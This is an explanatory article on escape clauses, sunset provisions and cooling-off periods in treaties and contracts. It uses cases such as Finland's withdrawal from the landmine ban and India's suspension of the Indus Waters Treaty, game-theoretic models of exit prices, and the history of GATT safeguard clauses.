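# Escape clauses, sunset provisions and cooling-off periods in treaties and contracts

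## Why agreements include ways out

Escape clauses, sunset provisions and cooling-off periods are exit terms, meaning provisions that let a party suspend, leave or delay a commitment without breaking the agreement. An escape clause allows a party to suspend an obligation for a time while the agreement stays in force. A sunset provision ends an agreement on a fixed date unless the parties renew it. A cooling-off period makes a party wait before it takes a drastic step such as a war, a strike or a lawsuit. In consumer law, the term also refers to a period in which a buyer may cancel. Exit terms appear in treaties, leases, supply contracts and labour agreements.

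### A lease and a treaty

Suppose an American soldier rents a flat for a year and in the third month receives orders to move permanently to a base across the country. The lease suited both sides when they signed it, but now it obliges the soldier to pay for an empty flat. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the soldier may end the lease by giving the landlord written notice and a copy of the orders. If rent is due monthly, the lease ends 30 days after the next due date, so a notice delivered on 10 March, with rent due on 1 April, ends it on 1 May. The landlord may not charge for early termination, but the soldier owes rent up to that day and pays for excess wear. A landlord who thinks this is unfair can ask a court to adjust the result before the lease ends.

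Finland joined the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, in 2012. Russia's war against Ukraine later changed the government's view of what the country needed for its defence, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*. Finland gave notice of withdrawal on 10 July 2025 and left the treaty six months later. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which also border Russia, approved withdrawal too, according to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025).

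The United Nations' *Finland* (2025), the notice that the Secretary-General circulated to the other members, quotes in full one of the convention's conditions on withdrawal. If the leaving state is in an armed conflict when the six months run out, its withdrawal takes effect only when the conflict ends. A government that waits for an invasion before giving notice therefore stays bound for the whole war, so a government that fears one has a reason to leave early.

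The soldier and Finland had each made a commitment, a promise that narrows what the promisor may do later. A commitment is useful to the other side in proportion to its credibility, the degree to which others have reason to believe that the promisor will keep it. Both promisors also faced lock-in: they would have had to keep a commitment after it had come to do more harm than good. (Whether mines in fact make Finland safer is disputable. The government judged that they do.)

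### When neither party can leave

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides a river system between India and Pakistan, does not let either country withdraw on its own. It stays in force until both governments ratify a new treaty to end it. India came to see the terms as outdated, citing population change and its need for clean energy, and asked for modifications. India says Pakistan refused to negotiate. On 22 April 2025 armed attackers killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, and the next day India announced that it was placing the treaty "in abeyance". India accused Pakistan of supporting cross-border terrorism and said the treaty would stay in abeyance until Pakistan credibly and permanently ended that support.

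The Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025) found that the Indus Waters Treaty, which provides for the court, does not allow one party to suspend the treaty or hold it in abeyance, and that India could not halt the court's proceedings by declaring that it had done so. The court left open whether general treaty law, such as the rules on material breach or a fundamental change of circumstances, might excuse India. On 31 August 2026, a tribunal ruled that India must uphold the treaty and limit work on a hydroelectric plant in Kashmir, according to The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026). India called the tribunal illegally constituted. Jacob (2026), in *India rejects Hague Court's Indus Waters Treaty ruling*, reported the foreign ministry's position that the ruling would change neither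 India's projects nor its decision on the treaty.

So the lack of an exit clause did not keep India complying. It meant that India stopped without notice, on a condition it set itself, and with no agreed procedure for resuming. India has gained little so far because it can use little more of the western rivers without new reservoirs (Hindustan Times, *17 months after abeyance*, 2026). This does not show that the treaty needed an exit clause. India's stated grievance was terrorism, which no water clause would have cured, and a treaty that either side could have left on six months' notice might not have lasted 65 years.

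### When either party can leave at will

The freedom to leave an agreement at any time does harm before anyone uses it. A landlord whose tenants could all leave overnight, for example, has little reason to offer a fixed rent for a year. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) discusses a larger case, in which a power plant might be built next to a coal mine and buy its coal under a long contract.

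Hart starts from the premise that every such contract is incomplete, because the parties cannot list every future event. The plant needs pure coal, but nobody can specify in advance every impurity that might matter. Ten years later, the problem turns out to be ash. High-ash coal costs less to mine but more to burn, and the contract does not forbid it. The parties can renegotiate (change the terms by mutual consent), but the mine can now demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal because the plant has no other supplier nearby. Economists call this hold-up. A plant owner who foresees it may instead build at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport for decades.

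In Hart's model the later bargaining goes smoothly, and the only waste is the investment that the plant never made. A gap in the contract is enough for the mine to make its demand. If the mine could also cancel at any time, it could make the same demand over every load of coal, even without a gap. Hart's remedy is for one firm to buy the other. States can rarely do that, and most tenants cannot buy their building, so they have to rely on the terms of their agreement.

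Parties can rewrite a bargain that has gone bad without an exit term, but only if the side that the old terms favour agrees. That side can refuse, as India says Pakistan did, or charge for agreeing, as the mine does. An exit term settles part of that argument before either side knows which of them will want to leave.

### Agreements with a court behind them, and agreements without

The soldier can rely on the right to leave the lease because officials will enforce it. A landlord who knowingly keeps the deposit of a tenant who has lawfully left, in order to claim more rent, commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Most agreements between states have no comparable enforcement, so the agreement itself must give the parties reasons to comply.

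*A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) gives the standard description of this second kind. A self-enforcing agreement lasts only as long as each party thinks it is better off continuing the agreement than ending it. The parties judge for themselves whether a violation has occurred, and the victim's only remedy is to end the agreement. Each party therefore compares what it would gain by cheating with the future benefits it would lose once the other found out. The Indus treaty falls between the two kinds because it has a tribunal to rule on disputes but no one to enforce the rulings.

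Theorists usually analyse such agreements with the prisoner's dilemma. In a simple example, two governments each choose, every year, between low tariffs and high ones. If both keep tariffs low, each gets 3 points. If both raise them, each gets 1. If only one raises them, it gets 5 and the other gets 0, because its firms keep their home market and still sell abroad. Whatever the other side does, a government gets more points that year by raising tariffs (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Two governments that play only once will therefore both raise tariffs and get 1 point each, though they could have had 3 each.

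Repetition changes this because a player can use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier moves, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. If each government keeps its tariffs low until the other cheats, and then keeps them high for good, cheating gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later year. A government that values each year's points at six tenths of the previous year's counts those later losses as 3 points. That is more than the 2 it would gain, so it keeps its word.

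Suppose an unforeseen surge of imports is closing factories, and for this one year raising tariffs unilaterally is worth 9 points to the government. Cheating now gains it 6 points and the expected loss is still 3, so it cheats. Under the rule that made cooperation possible, that single bad year ends cooperation permanently.

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, consider leaders who want an agreement to survive but sometimes face pressure at home that they cannot resist. A punishment harsh enough to deter ordinary cheating may then destroy the whole agreement. They propose an escape clause that carries a penalty for its use, and their model shows that it can support deeper cooperation than an agreement without one. The government breaks the rule for a short time, accepts the penalty, and then complies again. Its partners tolerate this because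 they may want to do the same later.

### Four questions about any exit

Exit terms differ along four lines, and the lease and the landmine ban already differ on most of them.

The soldier needs military orders to end the lease early, so the lease has a contingent exit, one that can be used only if a stated event has happened. Finland had to give reasons for leaving, but no particular event had to happen first.

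A party that uses a way out may have to pay money, compensate the other side, face retaliation or follow a set procedure. Neither the soldier nor Finland paid a fee.

The soldier has to wait between one and two months to leave, and Finland had to wait six months. A state at war has to wait until the war ends.

Agreements differ in who decides whether the conditions for leaving are met. Anyone can check the soldier's orders, and a court can step in, but Finland judged its own reasons. This is usual in arms control. Helfer observes in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that a few arms control treaties make a leaving state explain itself but generally let that state decide whether its explanation holds.

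The formal rules for reviewing an escape clause may not show how governments will use it. Several human rights treaties let governments suspend certain rights in an emergency, subject to international notification and review. Helfer describes a study of such suspensions between 1976 and 2007, which found that stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to use them. These governments generally stated which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments in countries with weak courts generally did not name the rights, and they kept the suspensions going for years. Both groups had the same reviewers under the treaties, so domestic judges and voters seem to have made the difference.

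| Device | What opens it | What it costs | How long it takes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard (the escape clause of trade law) | A surge of imports that injures a domestic industry | Compensation to exporting countries, or their retaliation | Temporary; the obligation then resumes | The importing government, subject to challenge before a trade tribunal |
| Damages | No event; a party stops performing | Usually expectation damages, which put the victim where performance would have put it | No set period | A court or arbitrator |
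| Force majeure | An event outside a party's control that prevents performance | Usually no damages, but notice and proof | As long as the event lasts; some contracts then allow termination | The affected party first, a court or arbitrator if the other side objects |
| Changed circumstances | A fundamental change that the parties did not foresee | No set price; the risk of losing the argument and being in breach | As long as talks or proceedings take | A court or tribunal, if one has jurisdiction |
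| Sunset provision | A date | The loss of the agreement, or the effort of renewing it | Fixed at signing | The calendar, unless the parties agree to renew |
| Withdrawal with notice | A party's own decision, sometimes with reasons | Usually no payment; the loss of the other side's promises | Most often six or twelve months in treaties | The leaving party |
| Cooling-off period | A planned war, strike or lawsuit; for consumers, a purchase | The delay itself; for consumers, usually little or nothing | Days to months | The law or agreement sets the wait; in some strikes an official starts it |

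Two rows of the table, damages and cooling-off periods, fit loosely. A party owes damages for breaking its contract, but if it knows the amount, it can treat them much like an exit fee. A cooling-off period before a war or a strike slows a party down but still lets it make the final choice. The table omits India's "abeyance" because the Indus treaty contains no such term.

### Two opposed expectations

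Exit terms are common in treaties. Helfer reports that Koremenos and Nau examined a random sample of 142 treaties and found that 60 percent had a clause allowing one party to leave. Almost all the human rights agreements had such a clause, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Withdrawals are concentrated in a small share of treaties. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, all from 191 of the 5,416 treaties in the data.

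Such clauses might weaken promises, because a party with an easy exit can leave as soon as compliance becomes inconvenient, or threaten to leave to get its way. In one of Helfer's examples, the United States used withdrawal and the threat of it in the 1970s and 1980s to press the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, to change their behaviour, and later rejoined. The threat alone may do harm, since states that fear a partner's departure have less reason to spend money on complying. Governments then have the same reason to be cautious as the firms in the power plant example.

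The other expectation is that exit clauses make deeper commitments possible. Helfer compares them to insurance, because a government that can leave a treaty if it turns out badly will sign more readily and accept stricter terms. Rosendorff and Milner, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, add that the longer an agreement will bind, the harder each side bargains over its initial terms. A clause that allows later adjustment lowers the stakes of that first negotiation.

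The same clause can both help and harm an agreement, because the benefit comes mainly before signature and the harm mainly after it. Much depends on how hard the clause is to use. If exit is too easy, parties use it constantly and the agreement restrains nobody, but if it is too hard, a party in real trouble breaks the agreement instead of using the clause.

Comparing how often parties break treaties with and without exits is not enough to show what effect the exits have. Rosendorff and Milner expect escape clauses where leaders are least sure they will be able to comply, and parties would break such agreements more often with or without an escape clause. A fair test also has to measure how much the parties promised, since a treaty that requires very little is easy to keep.

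## Models of the price of escape

Rosendorff and Milner's model also shows how large the penalty for using an escape clause should be. This penalty is the exit price, which is what a party must pay or give up to use an exit term.

### Comply, pay or leave

In their model, two identical governments first bargain over the exit price, then trade with each other year after year. Each year, a shock at home changes how hard firms press for protection. The shock could be a fall in world prices, a new technology or a change in campaign finance rules. Each government knows the pressure it faces now but not the pressure its partner faces, and neither can foresee next year's.

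Each year, each of two governments may keep its tariffs low, raise them and pay, or raise them without paying. If either raises tariffs without paying, both go back to high tariffs for good.

A government that raises tariffs makes the same gain this year whether or not it pays the exit price, but if it doesn't pay, it loses the rest of the treaty. If the gain is smaller than the exit price, the government complies. If the gain is larger, it pays as long as the price is lower than what the treaty's future is worth. In the model, K is the highest exit price a government would pay.

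If the price of escape is near zero, almost any gain exceeds it, so both governments escape almost every year, though the treaty lasts. If the price is above K, neither government ever uses the clause, and the first severe shock makes one of them cheat, although very patient governments may resist even the worst shock. At prices in between, a government under heavy pressure escapes, pays and returns. Heavy pressure alone never makes it leave the treaty, because it does better to pay a price below K than to leave.

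In the first stage, the governments choose the price that makes the treaty most valuable to them, or K if that price exceeds K. They agree on the price because they are identical. If they differed, a government that easily resists its lobbies would want a higher price than one that gives in to them. Rosendorff and Milner leave bargaining between such governments for later work.

Three claims follow from the model. The first is that governments unsure of the pressure they will face at home do better with an escape clause. The second is that using the clause must carry a penalty, which implies that governments will use a clause more often when the penalty is small. The third is that the clause makes agreements easier to conclude, partly because neither side knows which of them will need it more.

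Rosendorff and Milner offer suggestive evidence. Almost all trade agreements have escape clauses, while the main Soviet-American arms treaties let a state withdraw but not temporarily suspend its obligations. They take this as a sign that arms control causes fewer surprises in domestic politics. Another possible reason is that a state that suspends an arms treaty for a year may gain a military lead that its partner cannot undo afterward. For the second claim, they point out that governments used anti-dumping duties, which require no compensation, far more than the escape clause of world trade law, which does.

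In this model, the escaping government loses the penalty but nobody receives it, and the government's partner ends up exactly as badly off as if the government had cheated. The article compares the penalty to the compensation that trade rules required, but unlike the penalty, that compensation went to the partner.

No court collects the penalty. A government pays it because it would otherwise lose the treaty, and the international institution only has to confirm the payment and tell the other governments. Without that confirmation, they could not tell a paid escape from an unpaid one. They would have to punish both or neither, so no government would have a reason to pay.

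K falls as governments care less about the future, and Rosendorff and Milner conclude that some exit price can sustain cooperation however impatient governments are. This result is weaker than it first appears, because they count a paid escape as cooperation, and if the price is low enough for a very impatient government, that government will pay it in most years.

### A treaty in numbers

A hypothetical example shows how the exit price works. A treaty between two governments is worth 3 points a year to each if both comply, and 0 if it ends. A government that raises tariffs gains 1 extra point in an ordinary year and 10 in a severe year, and its partner loses 5 in either case. Each government has an independent one-in-ten chance of a severe year. Both have a discount factor of 0.7, so they value each year's points at seven tenths of the previous year's.

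Suppose first that the treaty has no exit, and that any breach ends it. If both governments always complied, the treaty would be worth 3 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 7 points to each from next year on. No government would give that up to gain 1 point, but it would to gain the 10 points available from a breach in a severe year, so the first severe year ends the treaty. The chance that at least one of the two governments has a severe year is 19 percent, so the treaty lasts about five years on average. Allowing for this, its future is worth only about 5.7 points.

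If escape is free, both governments raise tariffs every year. Each gains 1.9 points on average from its own tariffs and loses 5 from its partner's. That leaves each with 3 + 1.9 − 5 = −0.1 points a year, slightly worse than having no treaty.

If a government can escape by paying its partner 5 points, it complies in an ordinary year, when escaping would gain it only 1. In a severe year it gains 10 from escaping and keeps 5 after the payment, which covers the partner's loss of 5 from the tariffs. The treaty is now worth 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.5 points a year, and its future is worth 3.5 × 0.7 / 0.3, or about 8.2. A government that escaped without paying would save 5 but lose 8.2, so it pays, and the treaty survives.

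Any price between 1 and 8.2 would have the same effect. At a lower price, governments would also escape in ordinary years, and at a higher price, a government in a severe year would prefer to cheat. A price of 5 has the added advantage of exactly covering the partner's loss. Courts aim for the same result when they award damages for breach of contract, and programmers have built similar penalties into automated agents.

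If nobody receives the 5 points, as in Rosendorff and Milner's model, the treaty is worth only 3 points a year and its future is worth 7. The treaty still survives, but the highest price a government would pay falls from 8.2 to about 6.6. The best price is then just above 1, the lowest that stops escapes in ordinary years, because any points paid beyond that are wasted.

Downs and Rocke, in *Optimal Imperfection*, consider a treaty that sets no price for escape. Its members punish a breach for a limited time and then resume cooperation. In the example, the punishment is one year without the treaty, and a government that cheats loses about 2 points as a result. This deters it in an ordinary year but not in a severe one. The future is then worth about 7.2, which is more than with permanent punishment but less than with a payment of 5, because both governments lose a year of the treaty after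 each breach.

| Rule | When a government raises tariffs | Value of the treaty's future |
|---|---|---|
| No exit; a breach ends the treaty | In the first severe year | 5.7 |
| No exit; a breach suspends the treaty for one year | In severe years | 7.2 |
| Free exit | Every year | −0.2 |
| Exit price of 5 that nobody receives | In severe years | 7.0 |
| Exit price of 5 paid to the partner | In severe years | 8.2 |

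Short punishments deter less than long ones, so governments have to settle for a looser agreement in the first place, which is why Downs and Rocke call such treaties imperfect. They argue that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the world's main trade treaty from the 1940s to the 1990s, had such weak enforcement because its members faced occasional demands for protection that none of them could predict. The scheme needs both sides to see a breach when it happens and to stop punishing on time. If a punished government retaliates, the punishment becomes a long one.

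### Pressure that other governments cannot see

In the example, nobody has to check whether a government is really having a severe year, because only a government in a severe year will pay 5. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger 2005) models a treaty without such a price. Governments in the model can see each other's tariffs but not the political pressure behind them. The treaty sets one tariff ceiling for normal times and a higher one for exceptional times, and a government may use the higher ceiling for free. Any government that wants a tariff above the lower ceiling then says that times are exceptional, and nobody can disprove it, so in effect the treaty has only the higher ceiling. Such a treaty is no better than one with a single, well-chosen ceiling.

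Bagwell and Staiger consider three ways to discourage governments from exaggerating the pressure they face. In one, the treaty requires a government that uses the clause to apply one exact, very high tariff, which a government under mild pressure would not want. In another, the government must pay its partner an amount that rises with the tariff. If the governments are patient enough, these payments give the best possible joint result, because each year's tariff then matches the real pressure.

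The third method, which involves no money, bars a government that has used the clause from using it again in the next period. Pressure may be worse in the next period, so a government with a mild problem has a reason to save the clause. Current trade rules contain a similar limit, and Bagwell and Staiger offer the first formal justification for it.

A one-year ban would be too short in the constructed example. A government that escapes in an ordinary year gains 1 point and gives up about 0.65 in expected later use, so it escapes. A two-year ban raises that loss to about 1.06, so the government waits. However, a government that meets a second severe year during the ban has no lawful way out. It cheats, because cheating can gain it 10 and the treaty's future cannot be worth more than 8.2 to it.

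The result therefore holds only for governments patient enough to wait out a ban in a bad year, and governments that patient can often keep a treaty without an escape clause. For them the ban makes the treaty more flexible but doesn't make it more durable. Bagwell and Staiger prove the gain when the two ceilings differ only slightly and pressure is evenly spread between its lowest and highest levels.

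The governments in these models must also be able to see each other's tariffs, because a tariff above the permitted level triggers the punishment, a permanent return to high tariffs. If a government could hide its protection as well as its reasons for it, for instance in product rules that foreign firms find hard to meet, neither a payment nor a ban would restrain it.

Governments might instead prove that they are under pressure. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond 2017) assumes that an investigation can reveal the true pressure, at a cost. Each government can set any tariff it likes below a ceiling. To exceed the ceiling, it must undergo the investigation, which then gives it the tariff that is best for both countries together, without requiring it to compensate its partner.

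A low tariff ceiling prevents governments from raising tariffs at their partners' expense, but more governments then need costly investigations than under a high ceiling. The best ceiling tends to be lower when investigations are cheaper, so a workable escape clause can allow a stricter treaty.

The balance also depends on the size of the country. When a large buyer puts a tariff on imports, world prices fall and foreign sellers bear part of the cost, so its tariffs do more harm abroad. Beshkar and Bond find that such a country should have a lower ceiling and use the escape clause more often, at least until it makes up half of the world market. (Beyond that, a further increase in size reduces its trade with the rest of the world, and an investigation has less to protect.)

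Their data fit this pattern. Ceilings are lower, and escapes more frequent, for products where the importing country has more power over world prices. Across 106 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced GATT in 1995, actual tariffs in 2007 were below the ceiling for 54 percent of product lines. Governments opened escape-clause investigations for about 0.4 percent of them between 1995 and 2010. Most of the flexibility in trade agreements thus seems to come from loose ceilings, which governments don't have to invoke, so counting only the use of escape clauses would miss it.

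The model takes enforcement for granted, since no government in it exceeds the ceiling without an investigation. It also depends on the investigation finding the truth. If investigators merely accepted what a government told them, the upper tier would again be open to every government that paid for the procedure, though the expense alone might deter some. Real investigators look for a surge of imports and injury to an industry, which Beshkar and Bond treat as a rough stand-in for the political pressure that investigators do not measure.

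### When lobbies respond to the clause

In all of these models, pressure comes from outside, and the treaty does not affect how often it occurs. Buzard (2020), in *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions*, drops that assumption by letting an industry lobby add to the pressure that shocks create. If heavy pressure triggers the escape clause, the lobby has a reason to make up the shortfall in a quiet year. As long as it wants more protection than the clause allows, it does so in every quiet year, and the normal tariff never applies.

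Better detection of lies would not help, because the government is telling the truth when it reports heavy pressure. Compensation does not deter the lobby either, because the industry gets the whole benefit of the tariff while the rest of the country pays the partner. In the constructed example, a lobby that could turn every ordinary year into a severe one would make the government pay 5 points every year. The partner would be compensated, but the clause would no longer be a response to emergencies. A ban on repeated use can deter the lobby, because it takes away protection that the industry itself would want later.

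Buzard proposes that governments be allowed to use the clause only after economic events that outsiders can check, such as a jump in imports, and only for as much protection as the injury requires. A government that goes further breaks the treaty and faces punishment. The lobby may still push for more protection, but it can no longer use the clause to justify it. This would explain why the WTO's tests depend on imports and injury rather than politics.

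The remedy assumes that outsiders can verify the event without effort or expense. Even then, the permitted tariff may not match the political need, because a tribunal can estimate an industry's losses but not how many votes the government stands to lose. A government in serious political trouble may find the relief too small and break the treaty anyway.

Lobbies also change the role of patience. In the usual models, patient players are easier to hold to an agreement because they care more about its future. But a patient lobby may make an agreement harder to keep, because it will spend heavily now to get the government to break the treaty in the hope of years of high tariffs afterwards. Buzard finds that governments may have to accept a higher tariff from the start to deter such a lobby.

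### Promises about money

Economists have studied the same problem in monetary policy. A government promises low inflation, and workers and employers agree on wages based on that promise. The government can then raise employment by letting prices rise faster than they expected. Workers and employers foresee this and set higher wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. One remedy is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Such a banker keeps average inflation low, but does too little when output falls sharply.

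In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann proposed an escape clause for this arrangement. The government keeps the power to override or dismiss the central banker, at a cost to itself. In ordinary times the cost is more than the government would gain, so the banker acts freely. After an extreme shock, the government would be willing to bear the cost. The banker knows this and eases policy enough to keep the job. The government therefore never incurs the cost, whereas in the trade models governments sometimes escape and do incur it.

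Lohmann's solution requires the government and the central banker to see the same shock and to know what an override would cost. If the government cannot tell whether the banker is misjudging the economy, it may step in when it should not, or fail to step in when it should. The cost also has to be hard to change. If the government could lower it whenever an election approached, wage-setters would stop believing its commitment to low inflation.

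*Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) models a country that fixes its exchange rate but lets its policymakers devalue in an emergency if they accept a political penalty. The penalty must fall on them personally, because a loss to the whole country would not be enough to make them follow the rule that serves the country best. Obstfeld works out which shocks should justify a devaluation, then sets the penalty so that the policymakers devalue after those shocks and no others.

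A political price on devaluation works if wage-setters expect devaluations only in emergencies. If they expect them often, they demand higher wages to protect themselves, and firms cannot afford to employ as many people while the exchange rate holds. A fairly small shock is then enough to make devaluation worth its political price, so policymakers devalue often, as the wage-setters expected. The exit price and the economy are the same in both cases, except for what people expect.

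In one of Obstfeld's numerical examples, the chance of a devaluation in any period is 13.5 percent if people expect few devaluations and 44.6 percent if they expect many. His measure of economic loss is 1.90 for the first outcome, 2.65 for the second, and 2.16 for a permanently fixed rate. The escape clause can therefore do better or worse than a fixed rate, and its designer cannot choose which. In another example, a single exit price allows three outcomes, two of them far worse than a fixed rate. The right price leads to a single good outcome only in the mildest of his four cases, where policymakers have little to gain from surprise inflation and are fairly unwilling to accept it.

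More openness would not solve this problem, because the wage-setters in the model already know what policymakers want and what penalties they face. Real governments are in a worse position because nobody knows the economy well enough to calculate the right political penalty for devaluing. If the bad outcome is a serious risk, Obstfeld suggests making the penalty so high that nobody expects a devaluation, which amounts to giving up the escape clause.

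## Safeguard clauses in the world trade system

The trade models in the last section are loosely based on Article XIX of GATT, which permits safeguards. Governments have been able to use it since the late 1940s, so there is a long record of what they gave up to use it and what they did instead when they were unwilling to give that up.

### How a safeguard works

Article XIX lets a government suspend a trade obligation when increased imports of a product cause or threaten serious injury to domestic producers of similar or competing goods. The increase must result from both unforeseen developments and the government's own obligations, such as an earlier tariff cut. The government may suspend the obligation only as far and for as long as the injury requires. It must notify the other members and consult the exporting countries, normally before it acts. If they cannot agree, it may still act,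 and the exporting countries may withdraw concessions of roughly equal value.

The WTO guide *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products* traces the substance of Article XIX to a 1942 trade agreement between the United States and Mexico, which contained the first detailed escape clause. The negotiators who adapted that clause for world trade in 1946 described it as a temporary relaxation of commitments but set no time limit.

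The Agreement on Safeguards, which took effect with the WTO in 1995, added procedures and time limits. A government must now investigate before it acts and let affected businesses comment. Under the text published by the WTO, it must also publish a detailed analysis and may not blame imports for injury that has other causes. If it uses a quota, it normally may not push imports below their average over the last three representative years. According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, a safeguard may normally last four years, or eight with an extension, and developing countries may keep one for ten. The government must gradually relax the safeguard while it is in force. Afterwards it must wait before protecting the same product again, generally for as long as the first safeguard lasted.

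The agreement also lowered the exit price. Exporting countries may still ask for compensation, usually lower tariffs on something else they sell, and may retaliate if the talks fail. However, they may not retaliate during the first three years if the safeguard follows the rules and responds to an absolute increase in imports. (Imports that merely gain market share while domestic production shrinks can justify a safeguard, but they don't bring the three-year grace period.)

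A government facing a real surge in imports can therefore protect an industry for three years with little burden beyond the investigation. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, governments use the escape clause almost every year when the burden is that low. In practice they have rarely used it, mainly because they had other ways to get the same protection.

### The felt hat case

The first dispute over the meaning of "unforeseen developments" concerned women's hats. In 1947 the United States agreed to lower its tariff on fur felt hats and hat bodies. Fashions then changed in favour of foreign makers, and by mid-1950 imports were large and growing fast while American production was flat or falling. The United States withdrew the concession, and Czechoslovakia complained. Lawyers call this the Hatters' Fur case, although a separate American measure covered hatters' fur, and Belgium retaliated against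 that measure in 1952.

In a GATT working party's 1951 report, every member except the United States agreed that a development is unforeseen if it happens after the negotiation and the negotiators could not reasonably have been expected to foresee it. A change in hat styles did not qualify, but the working party accepted that American officials in 1947 could not have foreseen how strongly this one would affect competition, so the United States met the condition.

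The working party found the data on injury inconclusive. It gave the United States the benefit of the doubt and concluded that Czechoslovakia had failed to show there was no serious injury. It also observed that governments will sometimes take their own producers' fears more seriously than an international body would. The only restraint it added was advice to review the duties regularly and restore the concession once the industry could compete.

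Any government with a plausible case could pass a test applied this way. In practice, the importing country judged its own emergency, so if anything was going to discourage overuse, it had to be what the country would lose by invoking the clause.

### The decline of compensation

Article XIX does not mention compensation. Governments began to offer it because exporting countries could otherwise retaliate. The Senate Finance Committee's *The GATT Provisions on Compensation and Retaliation* (1973), a study by the US executive branch, describes one case of compensation and one of retaliation. In 1971 Canada put a surtax on imported strawberries. After talks with the United States, it agreed to remove the surtax by set dates and made other trade concessions, which the United States accepted. In the 1960s, when the United States raised its duties on sheet glass and Wilton carpets, talks with the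 European Communities (EC) failed. The EC raised duties on American plastics, synthetic fabrics and paints. It later lowered some of these duties as the United States restored its old rates on some of the goods.

Retaliation of this kind restores the balance of trade concessions between governments, but it does little for the firms that lost sales. A Belgian carpet maker, for example, gains nothing from a tariff on American polystyrene.

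By 1987 the GATT secretariat had found 20 cases in which a government had agreed to or offered compensation: ten in the 1950s, eight in the 1960s, one in the 1970s and one between 1980 and 1987. Compensation usually accompanied tariff increases, but by the 1970s about 70 percent of safeguard measures were quotas and other non-tariff barriers.

In his 2009 article *Seeking Escape*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc treated this decline as an objection to the theory of costly exits. He argued that governments had largely stopped offering compensation when they invoked escape clauses, and had come to justify doing so by showing that circumstances outside their control had injured an industry.

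The record supports Pelc on compensation but less clearly on price. As compensation became rarer, exporting countries more often invoked their right to retaliate, according to the WTO guide. The EC announced retaliation against Australia in 1982 over cars and footwear, against the United States in 1984 over specialty steel, and against Canada in 1985 over footwear. It put its losses in the Canadian case at 58 million Canadian dollars and proposed, among other things, to ban all Canadian footwear for a year. Canada disputed both the figure and the ban. Escape could therefore still be expensive, but the price depended on which countries a government had hurt, and the government could not know it in advance. A 1984 GATT report acknowledged that some members could retaliate more effectively than others.

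Justifying a safeguard can also burden a government, which has to pay for an investigation, admit publicly that its industry cannot compete, and risk losing the case. Beshkar and Bond's model, in which a government proves its difficulty and owes no compensation, fits the modern rules better than Rosendorff and Milner's does. But a demand for proof restrains only governments that cannot get similar protection under other rules with weaker proof.

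### Cheaper ways out

One alternative was the voluntary export restraint, under which an exporting country agrees to limit its own sales. Exporters often accepted because scarcity raises prices. Carmakers, for example, sold fewer cars but earned more on each one, at the expense of buyers in the importing country. The importing government avoided both retaliation and the need to prove injury. It could also single out one supplier, whereas members generally held that a safeguard must apply to imports from every country.

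Britain's imports of Korean television sets show why export restraint arrangements were attractive. In 1978 the European Economic Community restricted these imports under Article XIX without restricting sets from anywhere else, and many governments objected that the clause did not allow this. The Community dropped the measure after it reached an export restraint arrangement, which took effect in June 1979. In 1984 GATT's Director-General wrote that such arrangements clearly broke the rules and escaped them only because no government had formally brought the arrangements to GATT. Both parties had consented, so neither had much reason to complain. The WTO lists cars, steel and semiconductors among the products covered by these arrangements, which the Agreement on Safeguards banned.

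The other main alternative is the anti-dumping duty, a tariff on goods that a foreign firm sells abroad for less than it charges at home, or for less than they cost to make. It is formally a remedy for unfair pricing, so the importing country owes no compensation. Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, counted 150 Article XIX measures between 1947 and 1994, compared with 132 anti-dumping measures in 1993 alone. From 1987 to 1994, governments imposed 18 Article XIX measures and more than 700 anti-dumping measures.

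Bown's explanation starts with what happens if a government uses the wrong clause. Suppose an industry needs four years of protection, which will cost foreign exporters $100 million a year. Imports have risen only relative to domestic production, so there is no grace period, and a government that uses a safeguard owes compensation worth $400 million. It could impose a dubious anti-dumping duty instead. The exporters' governments would then have to bring a case, which might take two years and have a 60 percent chance of success. WTO remedies generally apply only from the ruling onwards, so the expected cost is 60 percent of the $200 million for the remaining two years, or $120 million. The government can avoid even that by dropping the duty if it loses.

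The WTO's dispute rules made it safer for governments to bypass the safeguard clause, because they limit retaliation to the harm a measure causes. Under GATT, an injured country could threaten disproportionate retaliation. Small countries can barely retaliate, since their markets matter little to a large economy. A government that harms only small exporting countries therefore has even less reason to use the safeguard clause.

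This argument is weaker when imports have surged in absolute terms. In the example, a safeguard would then cost nothing for three years and $100 million in the fourth, slightly less than the anti-dumping duty. Yet governments imposed only 20 safeguards between 1995 and 2000, compared with 333 anti-dumping measures between 1995 and 1997 alone, so direct monetary cost cannot fully explain why they used anti-dumping measures more often.

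Anti-dumping duties have other advantages over safeguards. A government can aim them at firms from one country, and has to show only "material" injury rather than "serious" injury. It can keep them for as long as reviews every five years support them. It can also blame foreigners, while a safeguard is an admission that the domestic industry has fallen behind. The anti-dumping rules also let a foreign firm settle a case by promising to raise its prices. As Bown notes, such a promise has much the same effect as the export restraints that the Agreement on Safeguards prohibits.

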